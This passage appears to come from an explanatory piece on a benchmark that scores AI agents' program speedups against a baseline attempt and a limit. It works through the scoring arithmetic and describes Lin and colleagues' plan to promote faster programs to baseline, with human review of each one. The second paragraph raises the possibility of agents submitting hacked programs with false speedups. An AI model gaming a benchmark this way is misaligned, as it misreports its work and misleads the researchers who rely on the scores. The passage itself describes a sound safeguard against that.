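Matching the baseline attempt scores 0.5 and reaching the limit scores 1. The score still depends on the baseline attempt, so a slow one inflates it. If the limit in the earlier example is 0.5 milliseconds, the 2-millisecond program scores 0.93 against the eager version and 0.42 against the compiled one. The ratio of the program's time to the limit is 4 in both cases, so that ratio is the safer figure to publish.

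To keep high scores hard to earn, Lin and colleagues plan to replace the baseline attempt with faster programs as agents find them. This makes an undetected hack more harmful, because a program with a false speedup could become the next baseline attempt and set a time that no legitimate program can match. They therefore require a person to review every program before it becomes the baseline attempt.
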